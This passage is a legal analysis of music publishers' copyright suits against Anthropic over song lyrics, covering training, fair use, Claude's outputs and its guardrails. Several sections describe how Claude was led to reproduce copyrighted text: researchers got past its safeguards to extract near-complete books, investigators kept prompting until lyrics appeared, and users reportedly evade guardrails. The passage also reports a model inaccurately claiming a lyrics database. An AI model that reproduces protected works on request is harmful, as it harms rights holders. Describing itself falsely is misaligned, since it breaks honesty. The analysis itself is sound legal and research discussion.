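The publishers own the lyrics, but the plaintiffs in *Bartz* also owned the words in their books, so ownership does not distinguish the two cases. Under 17 U.S.C. § 109(a), whoever buys a lawfully made copy may resell it or throw it away without asking the copyright owner, and the publishers themselves say that their licensees' songbooks are properly licensed. If the *Bartz* ruling is right about novels, it should also be right about songbooks.

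It may not be right, though. Section 109 lets the owner of a book sell it or otherwise dispose of it, but does not let them copy it. In *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018), the federal appeals court in New York considered a service for reselling digital music that removed the seller's file as it made the buyer's. The court held that this still created a new copy and that fair use did not excuse it. The publishers can cite that decision against the idea that one copy may replace another. Anthropic can answer that ReDigi ran a marketplace that competed with the record companies, whereas Anthropic kept its scans to itself.

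The publishers could also argue that scanning reduces their sales, since music companies sell digital sheet music one song at a time. Judge Alsup assumed that Anthropic's scanning had displaced some sales of digital books. He gave this little weight because, in his view, copyright does not entitle an owner to charge the same buyer more for a different format. Another judge could reasonably see a lost digital sale as the kind of harm that the right of reproduction exists to prevent.

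Different facts would probably help the publishers more. Judge Alsup noted that the scanning contractors may have made extra copies, but neither side had raised the point. He also refused to approve copies that engineers made from the library for purposes other than training. If the publishers find that a contractor kept its files, or that Anthropic made several working copies of a songbook, they can argue that the scanning did not replace one copy with one copy. Unlike the Books3 download, all of this happened in 2024 or later, so they sued within the three-year limit.

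## Training on lyrics and the fair use defence

Anthropic had to copy each lyric several more times to train Claude, regardless of how it first obtained the lyric. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), the company accepts in *Concord I* that it trained on the plaintiffs' lyrics, along with billions of other copyrighted works, and argues that this was fair use. The outcome of most of Count III in the August suit will probably depend on the same defence.

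### Where training makes copies

In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California went through the copies that Anthropic made of each book. A lyric would follow much the same path:

1. **Collection.** Anthropic saves the web page or book that contains the lyric, then copies it into the set of texts for a particular model.
2. **Cleaning.** Software strips out unwanted text, such as menus and page numbers, and saves the rest as a new file.
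3. **Tokenising.** A program splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. Nobody could read the result as a lyric, but a computer can turn it back into words.
4. **Training runs.** Computers load the tokens in batches, which makes temporary copies in memory. The model tries to predict each token from the ones before it. Software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the correct token becomes slightly more likely.
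5. **Storage.** Anthropic keeps the texts. The publishers allege that it also keeps every "data mix", or selection of training texts, including those it used only in experiments.

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music get some of this wrong. Training texts stay in files outside the model, but the publishers write that Anthropic "encodes" them into the memory of a "bare LLM model" and then begins fine-tuning it. Their account also skips the fourth step, which gives a model most of its knowledge. In a model like Claude, the vectors that represent tokens are parameters that training adjusts along with all the others. The publishers describe them instead as calculations of how close words are to one another in the training texts. If Anthropic removes copyright notices, it does so during cleaning, not during tokenising as the publishers claim.

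Their account of fine-tuning is more accurate, but they describe human workers as rewarding the model directly. In a method Anthropic researchers published in 2022, workers chose the better of two answers. A second model learned to predict those choices and then scored the first model's answers.

None of this weakens the publishers' basic claim, because the first three steps produce complete copies of a lyric. It matters more to whether Claude is itself a copy. Training only adjusts the model's parameters, so the publishers need evidence that Claude memorised a particular lyric closely enough to reproduce it. In November 2025, a Munich court accepted such evidence against OpenAI and held that memorised lyrics inside its models were reproductions. But German law has no general fair use defence. Judge Alsup assumed that Claude kept compressed copies of the authors' books and still held that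 training it was fair use.

The publishers treat each new Claude model as a new infringement, because Anthropic assembles a new set of texts for it. This helps them with the three-year time limit, since Anthropic released most of the models on their list after August 2023.

### The purpose of copying lyrics

Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four fair use factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copyrighted work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. A court weighs them together. Anthropic has the burden of proof because fair use is a defence.

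Sony and Warner did not have to answer the fair use defence in their complaint, and they barely discuss it. Their lawyers had already answered it for the Concord Music Group plaintiffs in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), and they are unlikely to argue something very different here.

The Concord plaintiffs rely mainly on *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) for the first factor. Andy Warhol made a portrait of Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed it to a magazine for a story about Prince. Goldsmith licensed her own photographs for the same purpose. The Supreme Court held that the portrait's new look was not enough to make the first factor favour the foundation. Courts have to examine the particular use in dispute and weigh any difference in purpose against the commercial nature of that use.

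The Concord plaintiffs therefore want Judge Lee to ask why Anthropic copied lyrics, not why it copied text in general. They say Anthropic wanted Claude to supply lyrics on request and to write new ones, so its purpose was the same as theirs. For example, an advertiser who needs a jingle could use Claude instead of paying a songwriter. They also say no evidence connects their lyrics to Claude's ability to write code or solve equations.

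Anthropic replies that it collected the lyrics along with other web text. According to Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026), it compares training to a person who reads poems and lyrics and "internalises the themes, substance and style", and says that the resulting abilities extend far beyond the texts. MediaPost's *Tech Industry Backs Anthropic In Copyright Battle With Music Publishers* reports that technology trade groups supporting Anthropic say developers analyse the works to "extract statistical patterns" and do not copy them for anyone to read.

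Sony and Warner cite some public evidence about Anthropic's purpose. In a dataset that Anthropic used for fine-tuning, a reviewer preferred an answer that copied the lyrics of "Hallelujah" to one that got them wrong. This suggests that fine-tuning sometimes rewarded accurate recitation. However, the dataset contains about 170,000 comparisons on all kinds of subjects, so a few requests for songs are weak evidence of why Anthropic collected lyrics.

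The two federal judges in California who ruled on fair use in AI training in June 2025 both sided with the AI company on the first factor. Judge Alsup found training Claude "exceedingly transformative" and compared the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria found Meta's training of its Llama models highly transformative too. The Concord plaintiffs object that both judges considered text in general instead of the books in each case, and gave too little weight to the companies' commercial motives.

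That objection is hard to apply to individual works. A model learns from all its training texts together, so a developer could rarely show what it gained from one song. The objection makes more sense for lyrics as a category. The Concord plaintiffs say Anthropic insists it does not need their lyrics for its business. That position may help Anthropic argue that the lyrics are worth little, but it makes the copying harder to justify.

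### Creative works, copied whole

The second factor favours the publishers. Copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones, and the Ninth Circuit placed song lyrics at "the core of copyright protection" in *Leadsinger v. BMG* (2008), a dispute over karaoke machines. Anthropic can point out that the songs are already published and that this factor rarely decides a case. The factor favoured the authors in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but they still lost on training.

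The third factor is probably less damaging to Anthropic than it looks, because a defendant may copy an entire work if its legitimate purpose requires that. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan whole books for a search service that showed readers only short extracts. The Concord plaintiffs say that Anthropic copied all or nearly all of each lyric, but it would be difficult to train a model on web pages without doing so.

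Judge Alsup used similar reasoning in *Bartz*. He focused on how much of a book reached the public, and the plaintiffs there did not claim that Claude had given users any infringing copies. That reasoning is less useful to Anthropic in a case about songs, because a lyric is short enough to fit in a single answer and the publishers allege that Claude often supplies one. If they prove it, Anthropic will have to argue that the training copies were necessary or that its guardrails kept such answers rare.

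### Lost readers and lyric licences

The fourth factor covers potential markets as well as existing ones. A court asks what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, so the publishers don't have to show that Anthropic alone has cost them a particular sum. They allege three kinds of harm, and the law on each is different.

The most straightforward market harm argument is that people will get lyrics from Claude instead of from a licensed source. The Concord plaintiffs license lyrics to LyricFind, Musixmatch, Genius, Spotify and Apple Music, among others. They also sell rights to use lyrics in remixes, karaoke products and greeting cards. In their view, Claude competes with all of these when it displays a lyric or works one into a new text.

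Neither judge in 2025 had to consider this kind of harm. Judge Alsup wrote that it "would be a different case" if Claude had given copies of the authors' books to the public. In *Kadrey*, Llama produced no more than about 50 words of any of the authors' books, even in response to prompts designed to extract them. Complete Music Update reported that Anthropic's position is that reciting existing lyrics is a bug.

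The publishers have a good legal argument here but will need better evidence of the amount of harm. Licensed lyric sites are usually free to read, so when a user asks Claude instead, the publishers lose their share of the advertising revenue rather than a payment from the user. That loss might be tiny for one answer and large across the whole industry, but the complaint contains no estimate of either.

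### Lost fees for AI training

The second alleged loss is the fee Anthropic would have paid for a training licence. The Concord plaintiffs say that copyright owners have made hundreds of agreements with AI developers, and that they themselves have licensed songs to several companies for training, including Udio and Klay Vision. Sony and Warner don't name the AI companies they have licensed, but Klay announced in November 2025 that it had licences from both.

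Udio and Klay make AI systems for music, so their licences are better evidence of a market among music companies than among developers of general-purpose text models. Universal also made its deal with Udio while settling a copyright suit, and a company being sued may pay for a licence it does not think it needs. A licence from Sony or Warner to train a model like Claude on lyrics, if one exists, would be much more persuasive.

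Anthropic says that copyright law gives the Concord plaintiffs no right to a market in training licences, and that their reasoning is circular. A copyright owner could charge for almost any use if the law required permission, so an unpaid fee counts as harm only if the owner was entitled to it, which is the question the court has to decide.

Judges Alsup and Chhabria both accepted that argument. Judge Lee was also wary of the claim when she refused an injunction in *Concord I* in March 2025. She wrote that the plaintiffs were asking her to "define the contours of a licensing market for AI training" while the question of fair use was unsettled (Brittain, 2025).

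Two federal appeals court decisions support the publishers. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the appeals court in New York counted lost licence fees against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles, because the journals' publishers had already set up a practical way to pay for copies. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit found that licences for a few photographs were enough to show that a market was more than hypothetical.

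The US Copyright Office took a similar view in May 2025, in a pre-publication report on generative AI training. It concluded that lost licence fees should count against fair use where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. The report does not bind any court, and Alsup and Chhabria ruled the other way a month later. But their cases concerned books, and the publishers can now point to more music licences than existed then.

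### Dilution by new lyrics

The third alleged harm comes from lyrics that Claude writes itself. The publishers do not have to show that these lyrics copy an existing song. They argue that Anthropic used their lyrics to build a product that can write competing lyrics in enormous numbers, which makes it harder for human songwriters to find listeners and earn money.

Streaming royalties show how this could work. Services such as Spotify divide a pool of money according to each song's share of streams. If songs with AI-written lyrics attracted 2% of streams and the pool stayed the same size, everyone else's royalties would fall by 2% on average. This could happen even if no AI song resembled any human one.

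Judges Alsup and Chhabria each ruled for the AI company on training, but they disagreed about whether this kind of harm counts under copyright law. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. He held that copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

Two days later Chhabria rejected the comparison, saying that teaching children to write is not remotely like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. He warned that AI could "flood the market with endless amounts of images, songs, articles, books", and expected copyright owners to win many future cases by arguing market dilution. The effect would depend on the type of work. For instance, a flood of AI novels might keep an unknown novelist from being noticed, while readers still sought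 out a famous one.

Meta won because the thirteen authors suing it had barely made this argument and offered no meaningful evidence for it. Chhabria's comments on dilution were therefore not necessary to the result, so other judges may give them less weight.

The Copyright Office had raised this point before he did. It warned in its report that the "speed and scale" of AI output could dilute markets for similar works, and mentioned royalty pools as one example. It also acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory".

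Chhabria's answer about scale seems right economically, since a class of gifted schoolchildren cannot write songs nearly as fast as a model can. It answers the legal objection less convincingly. That objection is that copyright protects particular works, not their owners' share of the audience. Anthropic makes it in *Concord I*, writing that fair use is "anchored on the problem of substitution, not competition".

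The Concord plaintiffs say that people use Claude to "proliferate AI-generated song lyrics in huge numbers", and that songs made with tools like it are saturating streaming platforms. Anthropic responds that Universal, one of those plaintiffs' parent companies, told investors in March 2026 that it had seen "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue.

The remark was unhelpful to Universal, which asked a court to find the opposite within a few weeks of making it. But the remark concerned Universal's current revenue, and the fourth fair use factor also covers harm to potential markets. It is also not an admission by Sony or Warner, so Anthropic would need to find out what those companies have told their own investors.

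Sony and Warner have not yet produced their own figures. They cite a study of readers' preferences by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, and another of demand for freelance workers, but neither measured the market for songs. They also note that Anthropic tracks how "Lyricists" use Claude. This shows that some people use Claude to write lyrics, but not how many released songs contain those lyrics. The publishers say that Anthropic has the information that would settle this, though Anthropic may not know what happened to a lyric after a user copied it.

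Even a reliable count of AI songs would not prove that copying lyrics to train Claude caused the competition from those songs. Other AI products can also write lyrics, and Claude might write passable ones after training only on songs and poems that are out of copyright. The publishers would want an expert to compare models trained with and without modern lyrics. Under the rule about widespread conduct, they should not have to trace each competing song to Claude, but they still have to connect the competition to the copying.

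### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The defendant, Ross Intelligence, had built a legal search tool using material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment.

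In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

Reactions were divided. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan argued that the court's fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). The Authors Alliance, which generally favours broader fair use, thought the court had done fair use a disservice (*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026).

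The decision helps the publishers less than its result suggests. Ross's tool did not generate text, and it competed with Westlaw more directly than Claude competes with a songbook, as *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) pointed out before the ruling. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, Ross conceded at the hearing that "at some level" its product and Westlaw were the same to a user. Anthropic is unlikely to concede that about Claude and a lyric website. But lyrics are much more creative than headnotes, so the publishers have a stronger argument on the second fair use factor than Thomson Reuters did.

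The *Ross* ruling refutes the idea that training an AI system is always transformative. It helps the publishers most if the court accepts their narrow description of the use, that Anthropic copied lyrics in order to offer lyrics. If the court instead accepts that Anthropic copied text to build a general-purpose model, *Ross* is easy to distinguish.

The same appeals court had ruled for a defendant in April, in *ASTM v. UpCodes*. UpCodes had republished technical standards word for word after governments made them part of building codes. The court thought this was likely fair use because UpCodes was telling people what the law required. Sterne Kessler adds that the standards organisation had failed to prove harm to its market. Neither decision binds Judge Lee, but both suggest evidence about the market may decide this case.

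### The motions in Concord I

On 23 March 2026 the Concord plaintiffs asked Judge Lee to rule without a trial that Anthropic had infringed their copyright in the lyrics to all 499 of their songs, in training Claude and in Claude's answers. They also asked her to rule that fair use excused neither. Anthropic filed a motion on 20 April asking her to find the training fair and reject the remaining claims. It also argued that the users who ask Claude for lyrics, not Anthropic, are responsible for the copies in Claude's answers.

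ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists two briefs from outside groups supporting the Concord plaintiffs, one from music organisations and one from publishers' and authors' groups, and four supporting Anthropic. The blog's author worked on one of those four, a brief by a group of copyright law professors. Publishers Weekly (2026) reported that the publishers' and authors' groups dispute Anthropic's defence, arguing that the training is not transformative and that it interferes with the licences copyright owners are signing with technology companies.

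At a daylong hearing on 21 October, Judge Lee seemed open to the argument that training on lyrics was fair use, and said that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. The mash-up remark was generous to Anthropic. The Concord plaintiffs use the word for answers that combine lines from existing songs, and compare these to commercial remixes, which normally need a licence. Judge Lee also wondered how to "slice and dice" the case.

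She was less patient at the second hearing, nine days later. Law360 reported that she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she had an "overarching concern" about not getting clear answers on the categories of output at issue. Those categories matter because the defence is much weaker for a complete copy of a lyric than for a new one. Her complaint was about outputs, so she had not necessarily changed her mind about training.

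Judges often test arguments that they later reject, so the two hearings are a poor guide to the result, though they make a divided ruling seem plausible. Judge Lee could find that training was fair use but that answers repeating lyrics verbatim were not. She could also leave important disputed facts, such as the effect on the market, for trial. Her order of 4 November in *Concord II* did not decide these motions, and no ruling on them had been publicly reported by early December.

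### What a ruling would mean for Sony and Warner

A decision in *Concord I* would matter most to the training claim in Count III, because Anthropic trained Claude on both groups' lyrics in the same way. Other parts of the August suit would feel much less effect:

| Part of the August suit | If Anthropic wins on training | If Anthropic loses on training |
|---|---|---|
| Counts I and II: torrenting | Little effect, because *Concord I* excludes the downloads | Little direct effect, but Anthropic could no longer easily use training to excuse the downloads |
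| Count III: scraping and datasets | Helps Anthropic if the court treats collection as part of training | Helps the publishers |
| Count III: scanning purchased books | Little effect, because scanning has a separate justification in *Bartz* | Little effect on the scans, but training on them would be harder to defend |
| Count III: training | Seriously weakens the claim | Greatly strengthens the claim |
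| Count III: Claude's answers | Depends on whether the ruling also covers outputs | Depends on whether the ruling also covers outputs |
| Count IV: copyright management information | Weakens the claim | Removes one defence, but the publishers must still prove the removal and Anthropic's state of mind |

A finding of fair use could also defeat Count IV, which requires a link between the missing copyright information and an infringement. After Judge Chhabria found that Meta's training was fair use, he rejected the authors' claim about removed copyright information, reasoning that there was no infringement for Meta to conceal. Anthropic could make the same argument here.

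Judge Lee's reasons would matter as much as the result. If she held that dilution and lost training fees can never count against fair use, Sony and Warner would have little chance of changing her mind in a second case and would probably have to wait for an appeal. If she accepted those theories but found the Concord plaintiffs' evidence too weak, Sony and Warner could try to present stronger evidence from their own licences, sales figures and experts. Their case also covers more models, up to Claude Opus 5, and AI songs have become more common since the Concord plaintiffs first sued.

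If Anthropic lost before Judge Lee, it could similarly argue that her ruling on early Claude models did not settle whether training later ones was fair, particularly if its guardrails had improved or the newer models had more uses unrelated to songs. That argument would be weaker if she based her decision on the copying itself and not on what the early models produced.

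## Lyrics in Claude's answers

Anthropic could be liable for the lyrics in Claude's answers even if training Claude on lyrics was fair use. If the training did infringe a song, the claim over answers would add little money, because the publishers can get only one award of statutory damages per song. That claim matters more if the publishers lose on training, though it could also help them win on training. In an August 2026 filing in *Concord I*, the plaintiffs argued that Claude's answers show why Anthropic copied their lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

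### Four kinds of answer

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music object to four kinds of answer, which raise different legal questions. Suppose that an imaginary songwriter, Nell Marsh, wrote a song called "Last Ferry" that begins:

> You took the last ferry in my winter coat,
> Now half the town is colder than the boat.

If a user asks for a song's lyrics and Claude supplies them, the answer is a verbatim copy. Anthropic could not plausibly argue that the answer differs from the lyrics, though it could still argue that the user made the copy or that fair use excused it.

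Claude might instead write "You caught the late ferry wearing my winter coat" and keep the rest. Small changes do not avoid infringement, whether deliberate or mistaken. A translation into Spanish would be an adaptation, which also needs permission. A country version of "Last Ferry" would be an adaptation if it followed the original line by line, but not if it kept only the idea of a lover leaving by boat, because copyright protects expression and not ideas.

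If Claude wrote a mash-up that put Marsh's first line between lines from two other songs, a court would have to compare the answer with each song separately. Copying a whole verse is probably enough for infringement, but copying three ordinary words is not. In *Newton v. Diamond* (2004), the Ninth Circuit held that the Beastie Boys did not infringe a flute composition by using a three-note sequence from it, because they had taken too little. One distinctive line could be a larger part of a short lyric than those notes were of the flute piece.

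Finally, a user might ask for something new in Marsh's style, and Claude might answer with "The baker kept my gloves the day you sailed". The line shares her interest in clothes and departures but none of her wording, so it copies nothing she owns. The publishers still list answers "in the style of" their songwriters as unauthorised derivatives. The Ninth Circuit held in *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984) that a work is derivative only if it substantially copies an earlier one, so this part of their claim is weak.

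The publishers have a better argument when existing lines appear in supposedly new songs. They allege that this often happens, even when the user names only a topic. They also say that Claude adds lyrics when a user asks only for a song's chords. A court should treat such answers as possible copies, whatever the user requested. Whether wholly original AI lyrics harm the market for songs is a separate question for the fair use defence.

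### How a model memorises a lyric

A model has memorised a lyric when training has made each correct next word so likely that the model can reproduce the text closely. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that larger models memorise more of their training data, and that models are more likely to memorise text repeated many times in it. Popular lyrics appear on many websites in nearly identical form, so they are especially easy to memorise.

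A long exact recitation is good evidence of memorisation because small uncertainties multiply. Suppose a lyric has 200 tokens and the model gives each correct token the same probability:

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole lyric without an error |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 99% | About 13% |
| 99.9% | About 82% |

The probability of reproducing a song is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model that can write good lyrics but hasn't memorized any would almost never produce existing ones by accident. Near-verbatim answers are common for the same reason, since a model that gives each correct token a 99% probability will still usually get one or two wrong over a whole song.

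If Claude recites a lyric, the lyric was very probably in its training data. Newer models can also search the web, however, and a lyric copied from a web page is not evidence about training, so the publishers would need to know whether search was on. Failure to recite a lyric is weak evidence that it was not in the training data, since the model may have trained on the text without memorising it, or its guardrails may have stopped the answer.

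Anthropic's employees knew that Claude memorised training data. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026) quotes an internal memo from August 2023 saying that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT". Sony and Warner quote a document from *Bartz* in which employees discussed how Claude reconstructs copyrighted training data "with little prompting effort".

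The publishers also allege that Anthropic intentionally trains Claude to memorise their lyrics. The documents are better evidence that Anthropic knew Claude memorised lyrics than that it intended this. Mann reportedly testified that some content is "worth memorizing", but that could refer to facts or famous speeches as easily as to songs.

### Lyric requests in Anthropic's training records

Anthropic has published HH-RLHF, a fine-tuning dataset of chats in which workers talked with early models and chose the better of two answers. The publishers quote one worker asking for the first verse of "I Am the Walrus" and another asking for an Eminem lyric in Beyoncé's style. In an exchange about "Hallelujah", the model said it had "an extensive database of songs and their lyrics" before reciting the song.

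The last quotation is very weak evidence, even though it sounds like a confession, because language models often describe themselves inaccurately. A model that has memorised a song can also recite it without a database. The reviewer's preference for the accurate lyric is better evidence.

The publishers also link the lyric requests to Anthropic's instructions, which suggested that workers ask for song recommendations or for text in a different style. Neither task requires a copyrighted lyric, so the instructions show that Anthropic expected conversations about music, but not that it told anyone to obtain lyrics.

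### What ordinary users received

The records of real conversations that Anthropic handed over in *Concord I* are more useful to the publishers. The publishers say these records contain verbatim lyrics from six songs they partly own: "Uptown Funk", "Redbone", "Stay", "Scars to Your Beautiful", "California Gurls" and "We Belong Together". They say the records also contain copied lyrics from more than 100 songs owned by other companies.

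According to Music Business Worldwide, the Concord plaintiffs say that Claude gave users lyrics when they asked for translations, chords, homework help and articles designed to rank well in search engines, and that some of these users had not asked for lyrics. This is the plaintiffs' description of the records, but it is based on Anthropic's own data rather than on tests meant to catch Claude copying.

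The publishers cite pages in the *Concord I* court file for the six answers. They do not print the answers or say which Claude models produced them and when. The six songs are a tiny part of the list in Exhibit B. The publishers may find more examples in discovery, but they have not yet shown that Claude's answers copied most of the listed songs.

The *Concord I* court ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million prompts and answers. The plaintiffs wanted a margin of error of 5% and Anthropic wanted 25%, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, and the court settled on about 11.3%. An absolute margin of that size would need fewer than 100 conversations, so the figure is probably relative to the number of conversations about lyrics. At the usual 95% confidence level, it implies about 300 such conversations in five million, or six in every 100,000. They would be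 rare, but there could still be many across all of Claude's users. This estimate includes any conversation about lyrics, whether or not Claude infringed in it.

### Whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The publishers say "scientific literature confirms" that Claude still delivers large amounts of copyrighted text. They cite *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), in which Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three competing models. The researchers first tested whether each model could continue a short passage from a book, then how much more of the book it would produce. They scored the results by the share of the book they recovered in long, nearly identical passages.

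Ahmed and colleagues recovered four whole books from Claude nearly word for word, two of them still in copyright in the United States. In the best case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of a book. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 76.8% and xAI's Grok 3 reached 70.3%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped much earlier, scoring 4.0% in one example.

This is strong evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had memorised some very popular books, but much weaker evidence that ordinary users receive copyrighted text, because the researchers first had to get past Claude's safeguards. The publishers leave out this step, which the researchers did not need for Gemini or Grok. Ahmed and colleagues also tested books rather than songs, and only one of the sixteen Claude models in the complaint. A model that had memorised a novel had probably memorised some hit songs too, but the study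 does not measure how many.

### Whether the user or Anthropic makes the copy

Anthropic argues that the person who asks for a lyric makes the copy. If a court agrees, the publishers could lose their whole claim over Claude's answers, because they have not accused Anthropic of contributing to infringement by users. The Concord plaintiffs did make such claims but are trying to withdraw them, and will be in the same position if they succeed. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026) notes that Anthropic had declined to agree to the withdrawal. Anthropic may have preferred to win a ruling on those claims.

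Anthropic is directly liable only if its own volitional conduct caused the copy. A photocopier's owner is not normally liable when a customer copies a book on it. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York applied similar reasoning to a cable company's remote video recorder and held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording.

Claude differs from a photocopier because the user does not supply the lyric. In his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), Justice Scalia similarly distinguished a copy shop, whose customers decide what to copy, from a video-on-demand service, which responds automatically to customers but chooses the films it offers. Anthropic resembles the video service in that it chose Claude's training data. But it chose billions of texts at once and did not assemble a catalogue of songs for users to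 request.

In their summary judgment motion, the Concord Music Group plaintiffs rely on the Ninth Circuit's decision in *VHT v. Zillow*. The court held Zillow, a property website, liable for photographs its staff had selected and tagged for a searchable collection, but not for those users had selected. The plaintiffs say Anthropic similarly selected their lyrics for training. They add that it would be unfair to blame users who received lyrics they never requested.

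That last point is persuasive, because a user who asks for a new song about rain and receives a verse from an old one did not choose to copy it and may not recognise it. Anthropic has a better argument when the user names the song. A court could therefore find Anthropic directly liable for unrequested lyrics but not for requested ones. That would be an odd result for the publishers, since requested lyrics are probably easier to find and prove.

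A student who asks Claude for a verse of a song to analyse may have a good fair use defence, but Anthropic might not be able to use that defence itself. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a federal appeals court refused to let a commercial copy shop rely on the educational purposes of the students who bought its course packs.

Amodei's testimony makes the defence more awkward. He said that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because doing so is "against the law". A chief executive's opinion does not settle a legal question, and he did not say who breaks the law, but Anthropic might have to tell a jury that he was wrong.

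### Lyrics requested by an investigator

The Concord plaintiffs say their investigators obtained verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics to all 499 songs by asking Claude for them, and that dozens of indirect requests also produced lyrics. Robert Leonard, a linguist, compared the answers with the songs for the plaintiffs and found the wording substantially the same.

Anthropic (2024) objected that the plaintiffs had caused these copies. The strength of that objection depends on whether the law treats the user or Anthropic as making the copy. If the user makes it, an investigator working for the copyright owner has permission, so there is no infringement. The investigator's request does not give Anthropic a licence if Anthropic makes the copy.

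Courts have often accepted the second view. In *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), a federal appeals court held that a photo laboratory infringed when it copied portraits for the copyright owner's investigator. The investigator was trying to find out what the laboratory would do and had not authorised it to copy. The Concord plaintiffs cite similar decisions about illegal streaming devices and karaoke.

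Investigators' results are less useful for proving that someone else infringed. Loeb & Loeb explained that this was a weakness of the first contributory claim in *Concord I*. The results are also a poor measure of how often real users receive lyrics, since an investigator can keep trying until Claude produces them.

Anthropic also wanted to see the investigators' unsuccessful attempts. According to Midpage, the court refused to order the plaintiffs to hand over every prompt and answer but left Anthropic free to ask again. Law360 reported that Anthropic was still asking for this material in December 2025, while the plaintiffs called the request overbroad. Without records of the unsuccessful attempts, nobody outside the plaintiffs' team can calculate a success rate, though a single successful copy may still be enough to prove infringement of that song.

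Sony and Warner do not describe any tests run by their own investigators. They could run some to fill gaps in Exhibit B, but results from today's models would not prove how Claude answered in 2023.

### The dispute over guardrails

A developer can train a model to decline requests for complete lyrics, or run separate software that checks a user's request or the model's answer. Anthropic says it has "always had guardrails in place", as TorrentFreak reported. Sony and Warner allege that Anthropic added guardrails because of the earlier lawsuits and that users can easily get around the guardrails.

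The plaintiffs in *Concord I* have given two accounts of when Anthropic adopted guardrails. They alleged that it had adopted limited guardrails before they sued, to show that it knew about users' infringement. In 2026 they argued that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after the suit, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the early guardrails were crude or did not target copyright, but Anthropic can fairly ask the plaintiffs to clarify.

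In October 2025, Judge Lee of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the first account only as a plausible allegation. Anthropic told her the account was "not true", and she said the company could dispute the facts later. Sony and Warner do not need to prove knowledge for their direct infringement claim, but proving it would help them show that Anthropic infringed wilfully, which raises the maximum damages.

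The publishers also say the guardrails show Anthropic's control over Claude's answers. They do to some extent, but a company does not become a direct infringer just because it could have prevented a copy. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 may also limit how the publishers can use guardrails that Anthropic added later as evidence. Under that rule, a plaintiff generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the defendant was at fault, although a court may admit it to prove control if the defendant disputes having control.

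Anthropic cites its guardrails to distinguish newer models from older ones. If the guardrails work, early examples of copied lyrics are poor evidence about later versions of Claude. The Concord plaintiffs respond that Claude still produced lyrics from "American Girl", "Dog Days Are Over" and "White Christmas" after they sued in October 2023. Three songs can show that the guardrails sometimes fail, but not how often they fail.

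Sony and Warner cannot rely on the guardrails agreement in *Concord I* because they are not parties to it and it protects only the songs of the plaintiffs in that case. They would need their own agreement or an injunction. The court approved the *Concord I* agreement in January 2025. It also covers Anthropic's future models and lets those plaintiffs report failures for Anthropic to investigate. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) noted that the court kept the power to resolve disputes over the agreement.

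The publishers also allege that Anthropic uses pirated LibGen books in connection with its guardrails. It might have a sensible technical reason to do so, since software needs a copy of a protected text to compare an answer with it. Preventing infringement is a more sympathetic purpose than building a free library, but Anthropic could have bought the books for either purpose.

### Anthropic's motions in *Concord II* and BMG

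On 3 August 2026, Anthropic asked Judge Lee to dismiss the claim in *Concord II* over Claude's answers. It argued that the plaintiffs had not given "even a single example of any allegedly infringing output", as Music Business Worldwide reported. The plaintiffs had already rewritten their complaint, so Anthropic wanted the dismissal to be final.

Judge Lee's ruling of 4 November almost certainly dismissed the claim over Claude's answers, the copyright management information claim, or both, because Anthropic had challenged no others. Law360's summary does not specify which. She let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, so Anthropic did not get the final dismissal it wanted. If she dismissed the claim over answers, the plaintiffs could presumably fix its main problem by adding specific examples.

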